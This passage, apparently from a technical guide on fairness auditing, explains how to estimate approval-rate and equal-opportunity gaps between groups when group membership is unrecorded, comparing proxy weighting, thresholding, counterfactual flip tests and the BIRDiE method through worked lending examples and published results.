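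(0.842 × 240 + 0.129 × 480) / 400 = 66.0%.

The same calculation for group 0 gives 76.0%, so the estimated gap is only 10.0 points. Weighting does worse than the crude label here, although it seems more careful and its probabilities are exactly right. The people with each value of S already come from both groups, and weighting mixes the groups again. Group 1's weighted rate is 80% of the rate for people with S=1 plus 20% of the rate for people with S=0, while group 0's is 10% of the first plus 90% of the second. The rates for S=1 and S=0 differ by 14.3 points, so the weighted gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × 14.3 = 10.0 points.

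When the label and the decision are independent within each group, the gap between labels is

true gap × [P(A=1 | S=1, Y=1) − P(A=1 | S=0, Y=1)],

which is 20 × (0.842 − 0.129) = 14.3 points. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, derive an equivalent factor from the label's error rate in each group and the ratio of the groups' sizes. They show that the factor never exceeds 1 in size, so under this independence assumption a predicted label can only understate the gap.

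The second proxy helps less than one might hope.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded group | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 points |
| Label S | 63.2% | 77.4% | 14.3 points |
| Weighting by S | 66.0% | 76.0% | 10.0 points |
| Z as a label | 66.0% | 76.0% | 10.0 points |
| Weighting by Z | 69.0% | 74.0% | 5.0 points |
| Weighting by S and Z together | 65.2% | 76.6% | 11.4 points |
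| Thresholding on S and Z together, at 80% | 61.0% | 78.9% | 17.9 points |

With a 50% threshold, adding Z changes nothing, because everyone with S=1 is more likely than not to belong to group 1 whatever the value of Z. With an 80% threshold, the estimate comes within about 2 points of the truth, but it leaves out the 308 people whose two proxies disagree. This improvement depends on the independence assumption, and with real mortgage data a higher threshold made the estimate worse.

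Weighting by S also distorts the counterfactual parts of the gap. In the earlier breakdown, where the lender favours people who apply at a branch, the direct, indirect and spurious parts were −5, −10 and −5 points. If S is also independent of age and branch within each group, weighting by S gives about −5 for the indirect part and −2.5 for the spurious part. The direct part stays at −5 because that lender responds to the group label by the same amount for everyone. These estimates add up to more than 12 points, whereas weighting the actual decisions gives a total gap of 10. An auditor can check for such a mismatch without knowing anyone's group.

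### Why correct probabilities give a biased gap

The weights leave out the lender's decision, which is also evidence about group. Among would-be repayers with S=1, 84.2% belong to group 1, but the share is 80% (192 of 240) among those the lender approved and 91% (128 of 140) among those it refused. Weighting assigns 84.2% of the approvals to group 1, or 202 instead of 192. Where S=0, it assigns 62 approvals to group 1 instead of 48. In total, group 1 appears to have 264 approvals among its 400 members, when it has 240.

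Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give a general formula for this error. They study overall approval rates, but the formula applies equally well among would-be repayers if every term is conditional on Y=1. In a large sample,

weighted rate for group a − true rate = −E[Cov(1[A=a], Ŷ | S)] / P(A=a),

where 1[A=a] equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures how far approval and membership go together among people with the same value of the proxy. For yes-or-no variables, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference in approval rates, where p is the share of those people who belong to the group.

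In the lending example, group 1's approval rate is 20 points lower at each value of S. The covariance is 0.842 × 0.158 × (−0.2) = −0.0266 where S=1, and 0.129 × 0.871 × (−0.2) = −0.0225 where S=0. The average, weighted by the 380 people with S=1 and the 620 with S=0, is −0.0240. Dividing by group 1's share, 0.4, and reversing the sign gives +0.060, which moves the estimate from 60% to 66.0%, as before.

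The weighted estimate is unbiased if, among people with the same proxy values, both groups have the same chance of approval. McCartan and colleagues show formally that weighting understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse at every value of the proxies, which is the situation that most worries an auditor. The error can be large. On North Carolina voter records that include race, the most popular BISG-based method estimated the gap between Black and white voters' Democratic registration rates at 24.1 percentage points, while the true gap was 54.6.

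Weighting can also overstate a gap. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group live in a rich neighbourhood, while 30 and 70 live in a poor one. A lender with an affirmative action policy approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The advantaged group's true approval rate is 10 points higher overall, because the disadvantaged group mostly lives where approval is rare. Weighting by neighbourhood gives a gap of 18 points because it applies each neighbourhood's overall approval rate to both groups, which overstates the advantaged group's rate and understates the disadvantaged group's.

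### When thresholding exaggerates a gap

In the same example, thresholding gives a gap of 46 points because it treats everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. If a lender instead approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true gap is 40 points, but thresholding gives 100. Weighting gives the correct gap here because both groups have the same chance of approval within each neighbourhood.

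Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the thresholded rate as well. It has three terms for each group, but they simplify to

thresholded rate − true rate = m · Δ₁ − n · Δ₂.

Here m is the share of people assigned to the group who don't belong to it, and Δ₁ is their approval rate minus that of the members correctly assigned. Similarly, n is the share of members not assigned to the group, and Δ₂ is their approval rate minus that of the members who are assigned to it. With the label S, people wrongly assigned to group 1 have an approval rate of 80%, compared with 60% for those correctly assigned, so Δ₁ is 20 points. Δ₂ is zero because members of group 1 have the same approval rate whether or not they are labeled correctly. The bias for group 1 is therefore 60/380 × 20 = 3.2 points, which is why the estimate is 63.2% instead of 60%.

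The two-neighbourhood example differs from this case in Δ₂. Members of the advantaged group who live in the poor area get fewer loans than those in the rich area, so thresholding represents the advantaged group by its most successful members and the disadvantaged group by its least successful. Residential segregation tends to produce this pattern when address is the proxy.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. They predicted race using only the racial mix of the applicant's census tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Weighting understates these gaps when white applicants have a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants in the same tract, and most applicants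 lived in tracts where this was true. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction, and weighting understated the gap only slightly.

The overstatement grew with the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants the method could not classify from 6.5% to 63%, and those it still classified came from the most segregated tracts. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that low thresholds are better, because the error at 50% was smaller only because two larger errors offset each other. They think segregation also explains most of the earlier findings that BISG exaggerates disparities, which had made the case against Ally controversial. Their preference for weighting seems reasonable to us, though mainly because weighting has a single source of error. An auditor who has reason to believe that group 1 does worse than group 0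 at every value of the proxies can at least report the weighted gap as an underestimate.

### More accurate predictions of group

If a predictor identified everyone's group perfectly, both methods would give the true gap. But a better predictor does not always bring the estimate closer to it. Awasthi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which people in Adult, an American census dataset, earn more than $50,000. Its true positive rates for men and women differed by 11.5 points. They then estimated this gap with several predictors of gender.

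| Gender predictor | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression on marital status, occupation and relationship | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

The least accurate predictor gave the estimate closest to the true gap. The support vector machine was a percentage point more accurate but nearly doubled the gap. Most of the estimates were too high, which independent errors could not have caused. The gender predictors and the income classifier shared most of their features, so a woman misclassified as a man probably resembled high earners in other respects.

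Even when a label's errors are independent of the decision, a more accurate label can give a worse estimate of the gap, because the estimate also depends on which group the errors fall in. In the lending example, S mislabels 140 of the 1,000 would-be repayers, 80 in group 1 and 60 in group 0. A label that never mislabels group 0 but misses 45% of group 1 makes 180 errors, yet it gives a gap of 15.4 points, closer to the true 20 than the 14.3 points from S. Everyone it labels 1 belongs to group 1, which more than offsets the extra group 1 members it labels 0. Awasthi and colleagues prove that when the two groups of would-be repayers are equal in size and the number of errors is fixed, the best label for estimating the gap concentrates its errors in one group as far as possible. A developer who tried to make the label fair by equalising its error rates across groups would therefore make it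 worse for estimating the gap.

The same problem affects developers who correct a model using predicted groups. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove that a prediction can be independent of the more likely group and still depend on the true one. They call the result folklore but could find no precise reference for it. Their counterexample can be restated using credit scores between 0 and 1 for two groups of equal size. In group 1, 80% of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the rest between 0.75 and 1. In group 0, 60% are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, and the rest between 0.75 and 1. The best guess is therefore group 1 for scores below 0.5 and group 0 for scores above 0.5.

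To give both guessed groups the same distribution of scores, the developer adds 0.3 to every score below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every other score. If the lender then approves adjusted scores above 0.55, it approves exactly half of each guessed group, but 60% of the real group 1 and 40% of the real group 0. The correction helps the members of group 1 with low scores and penalises those with high scores, whom the guess placed in group 0.

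In a second counterexample from Generali Lince and colleagues, a score adjustment is fair when it uses each person's true group. When it uses guessed groups instead, the share of people whose adjusted score exceeds 0.625 falls from 50% to 25% in one group and stays at 50% in the other.

The proposition concerns equal approval rates, but it extends to equal opportunity, since the two criteria coincide if every applicant would repay. It does not apply to the lending example, where S is independent of approval within each group. The gap between labels is therefore always 71.3% of the true gap, so one is zero exactly when the other is. In the counterexamples, the guess and the decision depend on the same score, and this independence fails.

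### Predicting group from the classifier's own inputs

Predicting group from the classifier's own inputs can also help, provided that the auditor uses all of them and weights by the predicted probabilities instead of thresholding them. If the lender's classifier is blind and X contains all its inputs, approval is independent of group given X, so the covariance in Chen and colleagues' formula is zero. Weighting by P(A | X) then gives each group's overall approval rate exactly in a large enough sample, even if X predicts group poorly. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by simulating approvals for their mortgage applicants based only on income. When they predicted race from income alone, the weighted estimate matched the true gap.

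Equal opportunity needs more than this. Suppose a lender looks only at whether applicants have a credit card, and approves everyone who does.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a card, would repay | 100 | 100 |
| Has a card, would default | 0 | 100 |
| No card, would repay | 100 | 100 |
| No card, would default | 100 | 0 |

An applicant with a card has a one-third probability of belonging to group 1, and an applicant without one has a two-thirds probability. Weighting all 600 applicants by these probabilities gives the correct approval rates, 33% for group 1 and 67% for group 0. But the lender approves half of the would-be repayers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. If the auditor applies the same weights to the 400 would-be repayers, she again gets 33% and 67%, a gap of 33 points when the true gap is zero. If she assigns each would-be repayer to the likelier group,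 she gets a gap of 100 points. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible predictor can fail this badly.

The weights are accurate for applicants in general but wrong for the ones who would repay, half of whom belong to group 1 with or without a card. The auditor needs

P(A=1 | X, Y=1) = P(A=1 | X) · P(Y=1 | X, A=1) / P(Y=1 | X).

For applicants with a card, this is (1/3) × 1/(2/3) = 1/2. For those without, it is (2/3) × (1/2)/(2/3) = 1/2. Weighting the would-be repayers by these probabilities gives 50% for both groups. The ordinary probabilities are good enough when the fraction on the right equals 1, meaning that members of both groups with the same inputs repay equally often. Unrecorded differences such as savings make this unlikely in lending.

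A predictor of race that ignores repayment is therefore not enough in general, even if it uses every input and its probabilities are exactly right for applicants as a whole. To estimate P(A=1 | X, Y=1), an auditor would ordinarily need either a sample that records group, inputs and repayment for the same people, or outside knowledge of how repayment differs by group among people with the same inputs, and census tables provide neither.

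### Counterfactual fair opportunity

Another approach uses a predicted attribute to test whether a rejected applicant would have to look like a member of the other group to get approved. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* for lenders whose models don't use the protected attribute. The method combines three components.

1. The decision model is the classifier under audit. The auditor only needs to submit profiles to it and see the results.
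2. The generator takes the profile of someone the model rejected and alters it until the model approves. It produces up to 100 altered profiles for each person.
3. The attribute classifier predicts group from the same features that the decision model uses. It classifies both the original profile and each altered one.

A related paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the procedure with Anna, a young researcher with a good income who has had a permanent contract for two months. A bank refuses her a loan. The generator changes the length of her contract, her monthly income and her regular transactions until the bank's model approves the loan. If the attribute classifier classifies the original profile as a woman's and the altered profile as a man's, the altered profile counts as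 a flip.

Write x for a rejected applicant's profile, x′ for an altered profile that the model approves, and G for the attribute classifier's guess. Counterfactual fair opportunity requires

P(G(x′) ≠ 0 | A=0, rejected, G(x)=0) = P(G(x′) ≠ 1 | A=1, rejected, G(x)=1).

Flips are allowed, but they must be equally common among rejected members of both groups, counting only people whose group the classifier predicted correctly from their original profile.

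Cornacchia and colleagues measure violations with two statistics. The first, CFlips, is the percentage of a person's altered profiles that flip, averaged over the rejected members of each group. The auditor compares the two averages. The second also takes account of how much the generator had to change. It ranks the altered profiles, with those closest to the original first, and gives the profile in position j a weight of 1/log₂(j+1). A person's score is

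nDCCF = (total weight of the profiles that don't flip) / (total weight of all the profiles).

A score of 1 means that no profile flips. With three altered profiles, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If only the closest profile flips, the score is 0.53, and if only the most distant one flips, it is 0.77. The flip rate is one-third in both cases. This ranking makes sense if small changes are more realistic than large ones.

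The experiments used three public datasets. Adult has 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000. Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and the favourable outcome is a violent crime rate below the median. German contains 1,000 loan applicants, whom the model classifies as good or bad credit risks. The protected attribute was race for Crime and gender for the other two. The researchers also made a second version of Adult with only six features by removing other sensitive attributes and everything strongly correlated with them. The table gives flip rates with 100 altered profiles per person. XGBoost is a standard model made of decision trees, and the debiased models are trained to reduce differences between groups.

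| Data | Decision model | Flips, men or white | Flips, women or other races | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | XGBoost | 9.1% | 79.5% | 70.4 points |
| Adult | Adversarial debiasing | 35.0% | 43.0% | 8.1 points |
| Adult, six features | XGBoost | 6.5% | 84.5% | 78.0 points |
| Crime | XGBoost | 5.0% | 83.6% | 78.6 points |
| Crime | Fair Classification (debiased) | 22.3% | 49.2% | 26.9 points |
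| German | XGBoost | 36.7% | 28.7% | 8.1 points, reversed |

The ranked scores show a similar pattern. For XGBoost they were about 0.90 for men and 0.23 for women on Adult, 0.94 and 0.19 for the two racial groups on Crime, and 0.64 for men and 0.73 for women on German. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that leaving out the protected attribute does not prevent discrimination, and that people in disadvantaged groups have to take on the traits of advantaged groups to get favourable decisions.

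The numbers for Adult and Crime measure something quite different from equal opportunity. On Adult, ranking three models by the difference in their flip rates reverses their ranking by equal opportunity. The true positive rates for men and women differed by 2.2 points for a random forest, 6.4 for XGBoost and 14.0 for the adversarially debiased model, while the flip rates differed by 73.0, 70.4 and 8.1 points respectively.

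### What a difference in flips can mean

Counterfactual fair opportunity differs from equal opportunity in that it conditions on being rejected rather than on deserving approval. Our original lender rejects 360 members of group 0, of whom 240 would default, and the flip rate counts those 240 the same way as the 120 who would repay. It also excludes everyone the lender approved, so it does not measure how often deserving applicants are approved.

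Consequently, a lender can satisfy equal opportunity and fail this test completely. Suppose people repay exactly when they earn at least $45,000, and the lender approves exactly those people. Group 1 has lower incomes, and the best guess from income is group 1 below $44,000 and group 0 above. Rejected members of group 1 whom the classifier guesses correctly earn less than $44,000. They need at least $45,000 to be approved, so the predicted group flips in all of their altered profiles. Rejected members of group 0 whom it guesses correctly already earn between $44,000 and $45,000, so the predicted group flips in none of their altered profiles. The flip rates are 100% for group 1 and 0% for group 0, although everyone who would repay gets a loan.

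The reverse can also happen. In an earlier example, a lender approves only applicants over forty, and age is unrelated to group among applicants. The lender approves 67% of deserving applicants in one group and 100% in the other. An attribute classifier trained on all applicants would learn to ignore age. If the generator changes only age, which is the only feature it needs to change, no profile flips in either group, so the lender passes despite its 33-point gap.

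"Counterfactual" also has a different meaning here. Zhang and Bareinboim, as well as Kusner and colleagues, define measures that use a causal graph to determine which of a person's features would differ if she belonged to another group. The generator uses no graph. It searches for inputs that change the model's output, and it may raise someone's income without changing the occupation that would have to produce it. Our applicant in group 1 earns $42,000, and the income equation implies that she would earn $52,000 had she belonged to group 0. The generator could stop at $45,000, where the lender starts to approve, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of group on her income. A flip shows that approved profiles resemble the other group's, which could be because group affects income or because group and income share a cause.

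Without a graph, the result depends on how the generator searches. Cornacchia and colleagues used two methods from DiCE, an open-source tool from Microsoft. One builds new profiles with a genetic algorithm and produced the results in the table. The other picks real people from the dataset whom the model approves. For the adversarially debiased model on Adult, switching from the first method to the second increased the difference in flip rates from 8.1 to 53.9 points. For XGBoost on German, the same switch reversed the direction of the difference, from 8.1 points more flips for men to 32.3 points more for women. The choice of attribute classifier mattered less on Adult, where three classifiers gave similar results.

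Keeping only people whose group the classifier guessed correctly creates another difficulty, because those people are not typical of their groups. The women who remain are those whose profiles look most like other women's, so the statistic describes them and not rejected women in general. On Adult, the reported accuracy figures imply that the classifier misclassified roughly 19% of the men and 8% of the women in the test data. On German, it classified 69% of people correctly, which is no better than calling everyone a man, and it misclassified 14 of the 31 women in the test set. For two of the decision models on German, no rejected women remained. The results list women's flip rate as zero in those cases, so men's entire flip rate appears as a difference between the groups. We would not draw conclusions from the German results.

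Finally, the attribute classifier needs labelled training data. In these experiments, the datasets recorded gender or race, and the researchers used those records both to train the classifier and to select the people it guessed correctly. A lender without such records would need labelled data from a similar population, with the same features that its own model uses. BISG can't replace the classifier because it predicts race from surname and address, so changing Anna's contract or income would never flip her predicted race. An auditor with group labels and true outcomes for the lender's own applicants could calculate the equal opportunity gap directly.

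The method is more useful for finding proxies that the decision model relies on. For each feature, Cornacchia and colleagues calculate the correlation between the change the generator made and the change in the attribute classifier's probability. On the six-feature version of Adult, moving people into craft and repair jobs tended to make their profiles look more male, while moving them into clerical jobs did the opposite. A feature deserves a closer look if the generator often changes it to win approval and the change also shifts the predicted group. This can pick up combinations of features and non-linear relationships that a table of correlations with group would miss, and it works when the auditor can query the lender's model but can't inspect it. The auditor still has to decide from the causal graph whether the feature is a mediator, a background variable or a fair sign of ability to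 repay.

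## Using a proxy whose link to the attribute is known

Weighting by correct group probabilities gave an estimate of 10 points for the lender's 20-point gap, because the weights did not account for the decision. An auditor can use the same probabilities differently and recover the full 20 points if she can defend an assumption about how the proxy relates to the decision. She also needs to know the probability of each group for each value of the proxy. Census tables provide these probabilities for surnames, and a sample of people who have stated their group can provide them for other proxies.

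### Two assumptions about surnames

The table compares the two assumptions about surnames that McCartan and colleagues describe, with the example of a manager who decides which job applicants to interview or hire.

| Assumption | What it permits | What it rules out | Hiring case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given surname and place, the decision is independent of race | The manager responds to surnames | Race matters in some way that surname and place don't capture | The manager sees only names and addresses |
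| Given race and place, the decision is independent of surname | Race matters, directly or through things like schooling | The manager responds to surnames, or surname reveals something else that matters | The manager meets the applicants but never learns their names |

Under the first assumption, Black and White applicants named Smith who live in the same district have the same chance. Under the second, White applicants in the same district have the same chance whether their name is Smith or Thomas. Both assumptions allow the district to affect the decision. A manager who reads the names and then meets the applicants may respond to both name and race, and then neither assumption holds.

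Weighting relies on the first assumption, which seems implausible for most lenders because race can affect approval through income, savings and many other factors that a surname and an address don't reveal. McCartan and colleagues consider the second assumption more credible unless surnames directly affect the outcome.

The choice matters because the data may fit both assumptions equally well. In the lending example, the reviewer's guess S corresponds to the surname. If the two groups have the same chance of approval at each value of S, the true gap is the 10 points that weighting gives. If S makes no difference to approval within a group, the true gap is 20 points. In both cases, the auditor would see the same approval rate at each value of S. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within a place, the two assumptions give the same estimates only if the proxy separates the groups perfectly or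 the weighted rates are equal across groups.

### One equation per surname

Write r for race, s for surname and g for place, as in the BISG formula. The approval rate of people with a given surname is an average over the races they belong to. Under the second assumption, each race's approval rate does not depend on the surname, so

P(Ŷ=1 | s, g) = Σ P(Ŷ=1 | r, g) · P(r | s, g),

where the sum runs over the races r. The auditor can calculate the left-hand side from the lender's file, and BISG gives the last factor. The only unknowns are the approval rates by race. Each surname adds an equation but no new unknowns.

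For the lender, let t₁ and t₀ be the approval rates of would-be repayers in groups 1 and 0. With the approval rates and group probabilities we found earlier for S=1 and S=0, the two equations are

0.632 = 0.842 t₁ + 0.158 t₀

0.774 = 0.129 t₁ + 0.871 t₀.

These equations are easier to solve as numbers of people. Multiplying the first by the 380 people with S=1 and the second by the 620 with S=0 gives 240 = 320 t₁ + 60 t₀ and 480 = 80 t₁ + 540 t₀. Subtracting the first from four times the second gives 1,680 = 2,100 t₀, so t₀ is 80% and t₁ is 60%, which are the true rates. The 20-point gap between them equals the 14.3-point gap between labels divided by 0.713, the difference in the probability of belonging to group 1 between people with S=1 and people with S=0.

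The equations have a unique solution only if the surnames differ enough in their racial mix. With two groups, the auditor needs two surnames with different mixes, but with three groups, three such surnames may not be enough. For example, if every surname had twice as many Hispanic as Asian bearers, no number of surnames would separate the approval rates of those two groups. In general, the table of probabilities P(r | s, g), with a row for each surname and a column for each race, must have rank equal to the number of races, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others.

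The equations must also agree with one another, which means that the rank stays the same when we add the surnames' approval rates as another column. If a third value of S gave a 50% probability of belonging to group 1, its approval rate should be 70%. If it were 75% in a very large sample, no pair of rates would satisfy all three equations, so at least one assumption would be false.

A proxy can meet the rank condition and still be nearly useless. If the two probabilities were 42% and 38% instead of 84.2% and 12.9%, the auditor would divide the gap between labels by 0.04, and a 1-point sampling error in that gap would become a 25-point error in the answer. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* recommends measuring this sensitivity with the condition number of the table, which grows with the effect that small errors in the data can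 have on the solution. For mortgage applicants in Los Angeles, the condition number was about 10 using surname and census tract, and about 30 using surname alone.

To allow for place, the auditor solves the equations separately in each area, then averages each race's rates across areas, weighted by how many members of that race live in each. Without this step, a lender's use of postcodes would be a serious problem. The least-squares method in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* instead solves one set of equations for all areas, so it works only if neither surname nor place affects approval within a race. In the paper's simulations, this method became less accurate than weighting or thresholding when living in one area changed the chance of approval by around 30 percentage points. Using surnames alone avoids the problem but gives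 noisier estimates.

### BIRDiE

Solving the equations by least squares can produce approval rates below 0% or above 100%, especially in areas with few applicants. McCartan and colleagues therefore developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It uses surname as an instrument, meaning that surname is related to race but unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place.

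BIRDiE takes as input each person's race probabilities (usually from BISG), outcome, place and any other recorded characteristics. The auditor also chooses a model of how the outcome depends on race and place. The 2024 preprint by McCartan and colleagues describes three such models.

| Model | Outcome rates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | One rate for each race, the same everywhere | Can be wrong if rates vary by place |
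| No pooling | A separate rate for each race in each place | Depends heavily on the prior where there are few people |
| Mixed effects | Separate rates, pulled towards an overall rate where data are scarce | Slower, and the auditor has to choose its structure |

Unless computing power is very limited, the preprint recommends the mixed-effects model, with characteristics of each area, such as its racial mix and income level, as additional predictors.

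An expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. The expectation step updates each person's race probabilities using the outcome and the current estimates of the rates:

P(r | s, g, ŷ) ∝ P(r | s, g) · P(ŷ | r, g),

where ŷ is the decision that person received. The maximisation step re-estimates the rates, counting each person partly in each race according to the updated probabilities. The algorithm repeats both steps until the rates stop changing.

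For the lender, we can start from the weighted estimates and ignore the prior. The middle columns show the probability of belonging to group 1.

| | S=1, approved | S=1, refused | S=0, approved | S=0, refused | Rate, group 1 | Rate, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84.2% | 84.2% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| First round | 82.2% | 88.3% | 11.4% | 17.3% | 63.0% | 78.0% |
| Second round | 81.2% | 90.0% | 10.7% | 19.9% | 61.5% | 79.0% |
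| Final | 80.0% | 91.4% | 10.0% | 22.9% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

At the start, refused applicants are no more likely to belong to group 1 than approved applicants with the same label. Each round corrects this a little, and the final probabilities match the true shares. Weighting by these final probabilities gives the correct rates, so an auditor who already uses weighting can keep her procedure and replace only the probabilities. Many organisations still weight by probabilities that ignore the outcome. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this when auditing its ranking models, although its system also uses voluntary self-reports from about 6% of its American members.

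On a million voter records, the mixed-effects model took at most 23 seconds on a laptop. The free software package *birdie* (McCartan, 2026) works directly from BISG probabilities. The algorithm does not produce margins of error, but the auditor can get them by resampling. In a large file these margins will be small, and even minor violations of the assumptions will probably matter more.

### Tests against recorded race

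McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a random million voters from the North Carolina records, hiding their race. In these records, the gap between Black and White voters' Democratic registration is 54.6 points, which weighting estimated at 24.1. In the preprint, thresholding estimated the gap at 32.5 points, BIRDiE with mixed effects at 48.5, and BIRDiE without pooling at 47.9, so the choice between the two BIRDiE models made little difference. The journal version (2025) revised the estimate from the most popular existing method to 16.8 points and the BIRDiE estimate to 48.8. BIRDiE therefore removed about 85% of that method's error, but still understated the gap by about 6 points.

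McCartan and colleagues predicted 76.2% of voters' races correctly when they used each voter's county and 79.6% when they used the census block, but the more accurate predictions only slightly improved their estimates of party registration. They conclude that calibration matters more than accuracy. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a 70% probability of being Black are Black.

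Party registration is a favourable case, because there is little reason for a surname to affect it within a race. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares BIRDiE with race predictions from a language model. BIRDiE was more accurate for party registration, but it overestimated the racial gap for two outcomes that vary strongly by place. The paper attributes this to BIRDiE's assumption that, within each race, the outcome is unrelated to the inputs used to calculate the race probabilities. The complete-pooling model does assume this, but models with separate rates for each place don't need place to be unrelated to the outcome, so an auditor of a lender that uses postcodes should choose one of those.

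The test closest to our lender's case uses 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023, which record race. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of White applicants'. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* reports a typical error in this ratio of 10.6 percentage points for weighting and 2.2 for least squares. We would not expect so large an improvement in a real audit, because the test guarantees that surname is related to approval only through race. The file had no surnames, so the researchers drew them at random according to each applicant's race.

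The least-squares estimate also started from better race probabilities. Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's residents but 17% of the applicants, so the researchers adjusted the census figures for applicants' incomes to reduce this mismatch. The weighted estimate it was compared with used the unadjusted figures. The adjusted figures even gave better estimates than the applicants' actual racial mix did, which suggests that some errors cancelled out.

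### The mortgage interest deduction

McCartan and colleagues also used BIRDiE to study race and the US mortgage interest deduction, which lets homeowners subtract mortgage interest from their taxable income. The tax authority does not ask taxpayers' race, so the preprint uses the surname and address of the main filer. It analyses 17.1 million returns for 2019, a tenth of the total.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
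|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of filers who claim the deduction | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |
| Average deduction over all filers | $1,400 | $600 | $600 | $2,100 |

Black filers claim less often than White filers, by about as much as we would expect from the difference in how many have mortgages. Hispanic filers claim 2.5 percentage points less often than their rate of having mortgages would predict. We have no recorded race to check these estimates against. The second assumption seems reasonable for Black and White filers, since the tax rules do not depend on names. It is more doubtful for Asian filers, because their surnames can indicate national origin, and incomes and rates of home ownership differ by national origin.

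### From approval rates to equal opportunity

So far we have solved for approval rates among people who would repay, using probabilities of group membership for those same people. BISG's general probabilities are wrong for would-be repayers if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose that only a third of group 1 would repay, instead of two-thirds, and that the lender still approves 60% of those who would. Using the general probabilities in the equations would then give a gap of 18.5 points instead of the true 20.

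The auditor can avoid this by including all applicants and treating repayment and approval together as one outcome with four values. McCartan and colleagues propose combining two outcomes like this, giving the example of a bank's approvals and a measure of creditworthiness, and mention that the results could be used to compute fairness measures. They test their method on voters, so the application to equal opportunity here is derived from their method.

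For the original 1,500 applicants, the auditor sees how common each of the four outcomes is among people with S=1 and among people with S=0. If S is unrelated to both repayment and approval within each group, these shares give two equations per outcome, which the auditor solves for that outcome's share in each group.

| Outcome | S=1 (570 people) | S=0 (930 people) | Solution for group 1 | Solution for group 0 |
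|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 42.1% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Would repay, refused | 24.6% | 15.1% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Would default, approved | 17.9% | 8.4% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Would default, refused | 15.4% | 24.9% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

Each group's true positive rate is then a ratio:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(Y=1, Ŷ=1 | A=a) / [P(Y=1, Ŷ=1 | A=a) + P(Y=1, Ŷ=0 | A=a)].

This is 40.0 / 66.7 = 60% for group 1 and 53.3 / 66.7 = 80% for group 0. The last two rows give the approval rates of people who would default, which equalized odds also requires. An auditor who solves the equations separately for each area should average the four shares over areas before taking the ratio, because people who would repay may be spread across areas differently from other applicants.

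This method requires surname to be unrelated to the combination of repayment and approval among people of the same race in the same place. That is a stronger requirement than the one for approval rates alone. It can fail even if the lender never sees surnames. For example, if surnames indicate national origins that differ in family savings, they will predict repayment.

The closest published test estimated party registration in North Carolina separately for people who did and did not vote in 2020. McCartan and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, the largest error in any probability computed from the estimated distribution. The error was 0.051 for BIRDiE, compared with 0.147 for thresholding and 0.196 for weighting. Estimating turnout first, updating the race probabilities, and then estimating party gave almost the same result as estimating turnout and party together.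 This two-step version should work better when the outcomes have many possible values.

A real lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so the auditor can't compute both of the first two rows of the solution. She can still solve for three outcomes: approved and repaid, approved and defaulted, and refused. This gives her the numerators of the two ratios without knowing anyone's group, but she still needs one of the methods for selective labels to estimate the denominators.

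The auditor could in principle use the same approach to estimate the counterfactual error rates. If she treats income, age and repayment as one combined outcome, the equations give the distribution of income and age among each group's would-be repayers. When the explanation criterion holds, she can put these distributions into the formulas for the direct, indirect and spurious parts. But this requires surname to be unrelated to income and age as well, within each race and place, which is often hard to believe for income.

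### National origins within a race category

Most of these doubts arise because census categories combine people whose surnames and circumstances differ. The resulting error can be large and can go in either direction. Suppose that group 1's 400 would-be repayers come equally from two national origins, and that the lender approves 80% of the first and 40% of the second. The group's overall rate is still 60%, and the true gap is still 20 points. The auditor's proxy is a list of surnames that covers 320 people in group 1 and 60 in group 0, as S=1 did. The equations give a gap of 10.5 points if the 320 include everyone of the first origin, and 29.5 points if they include everyone of the second.

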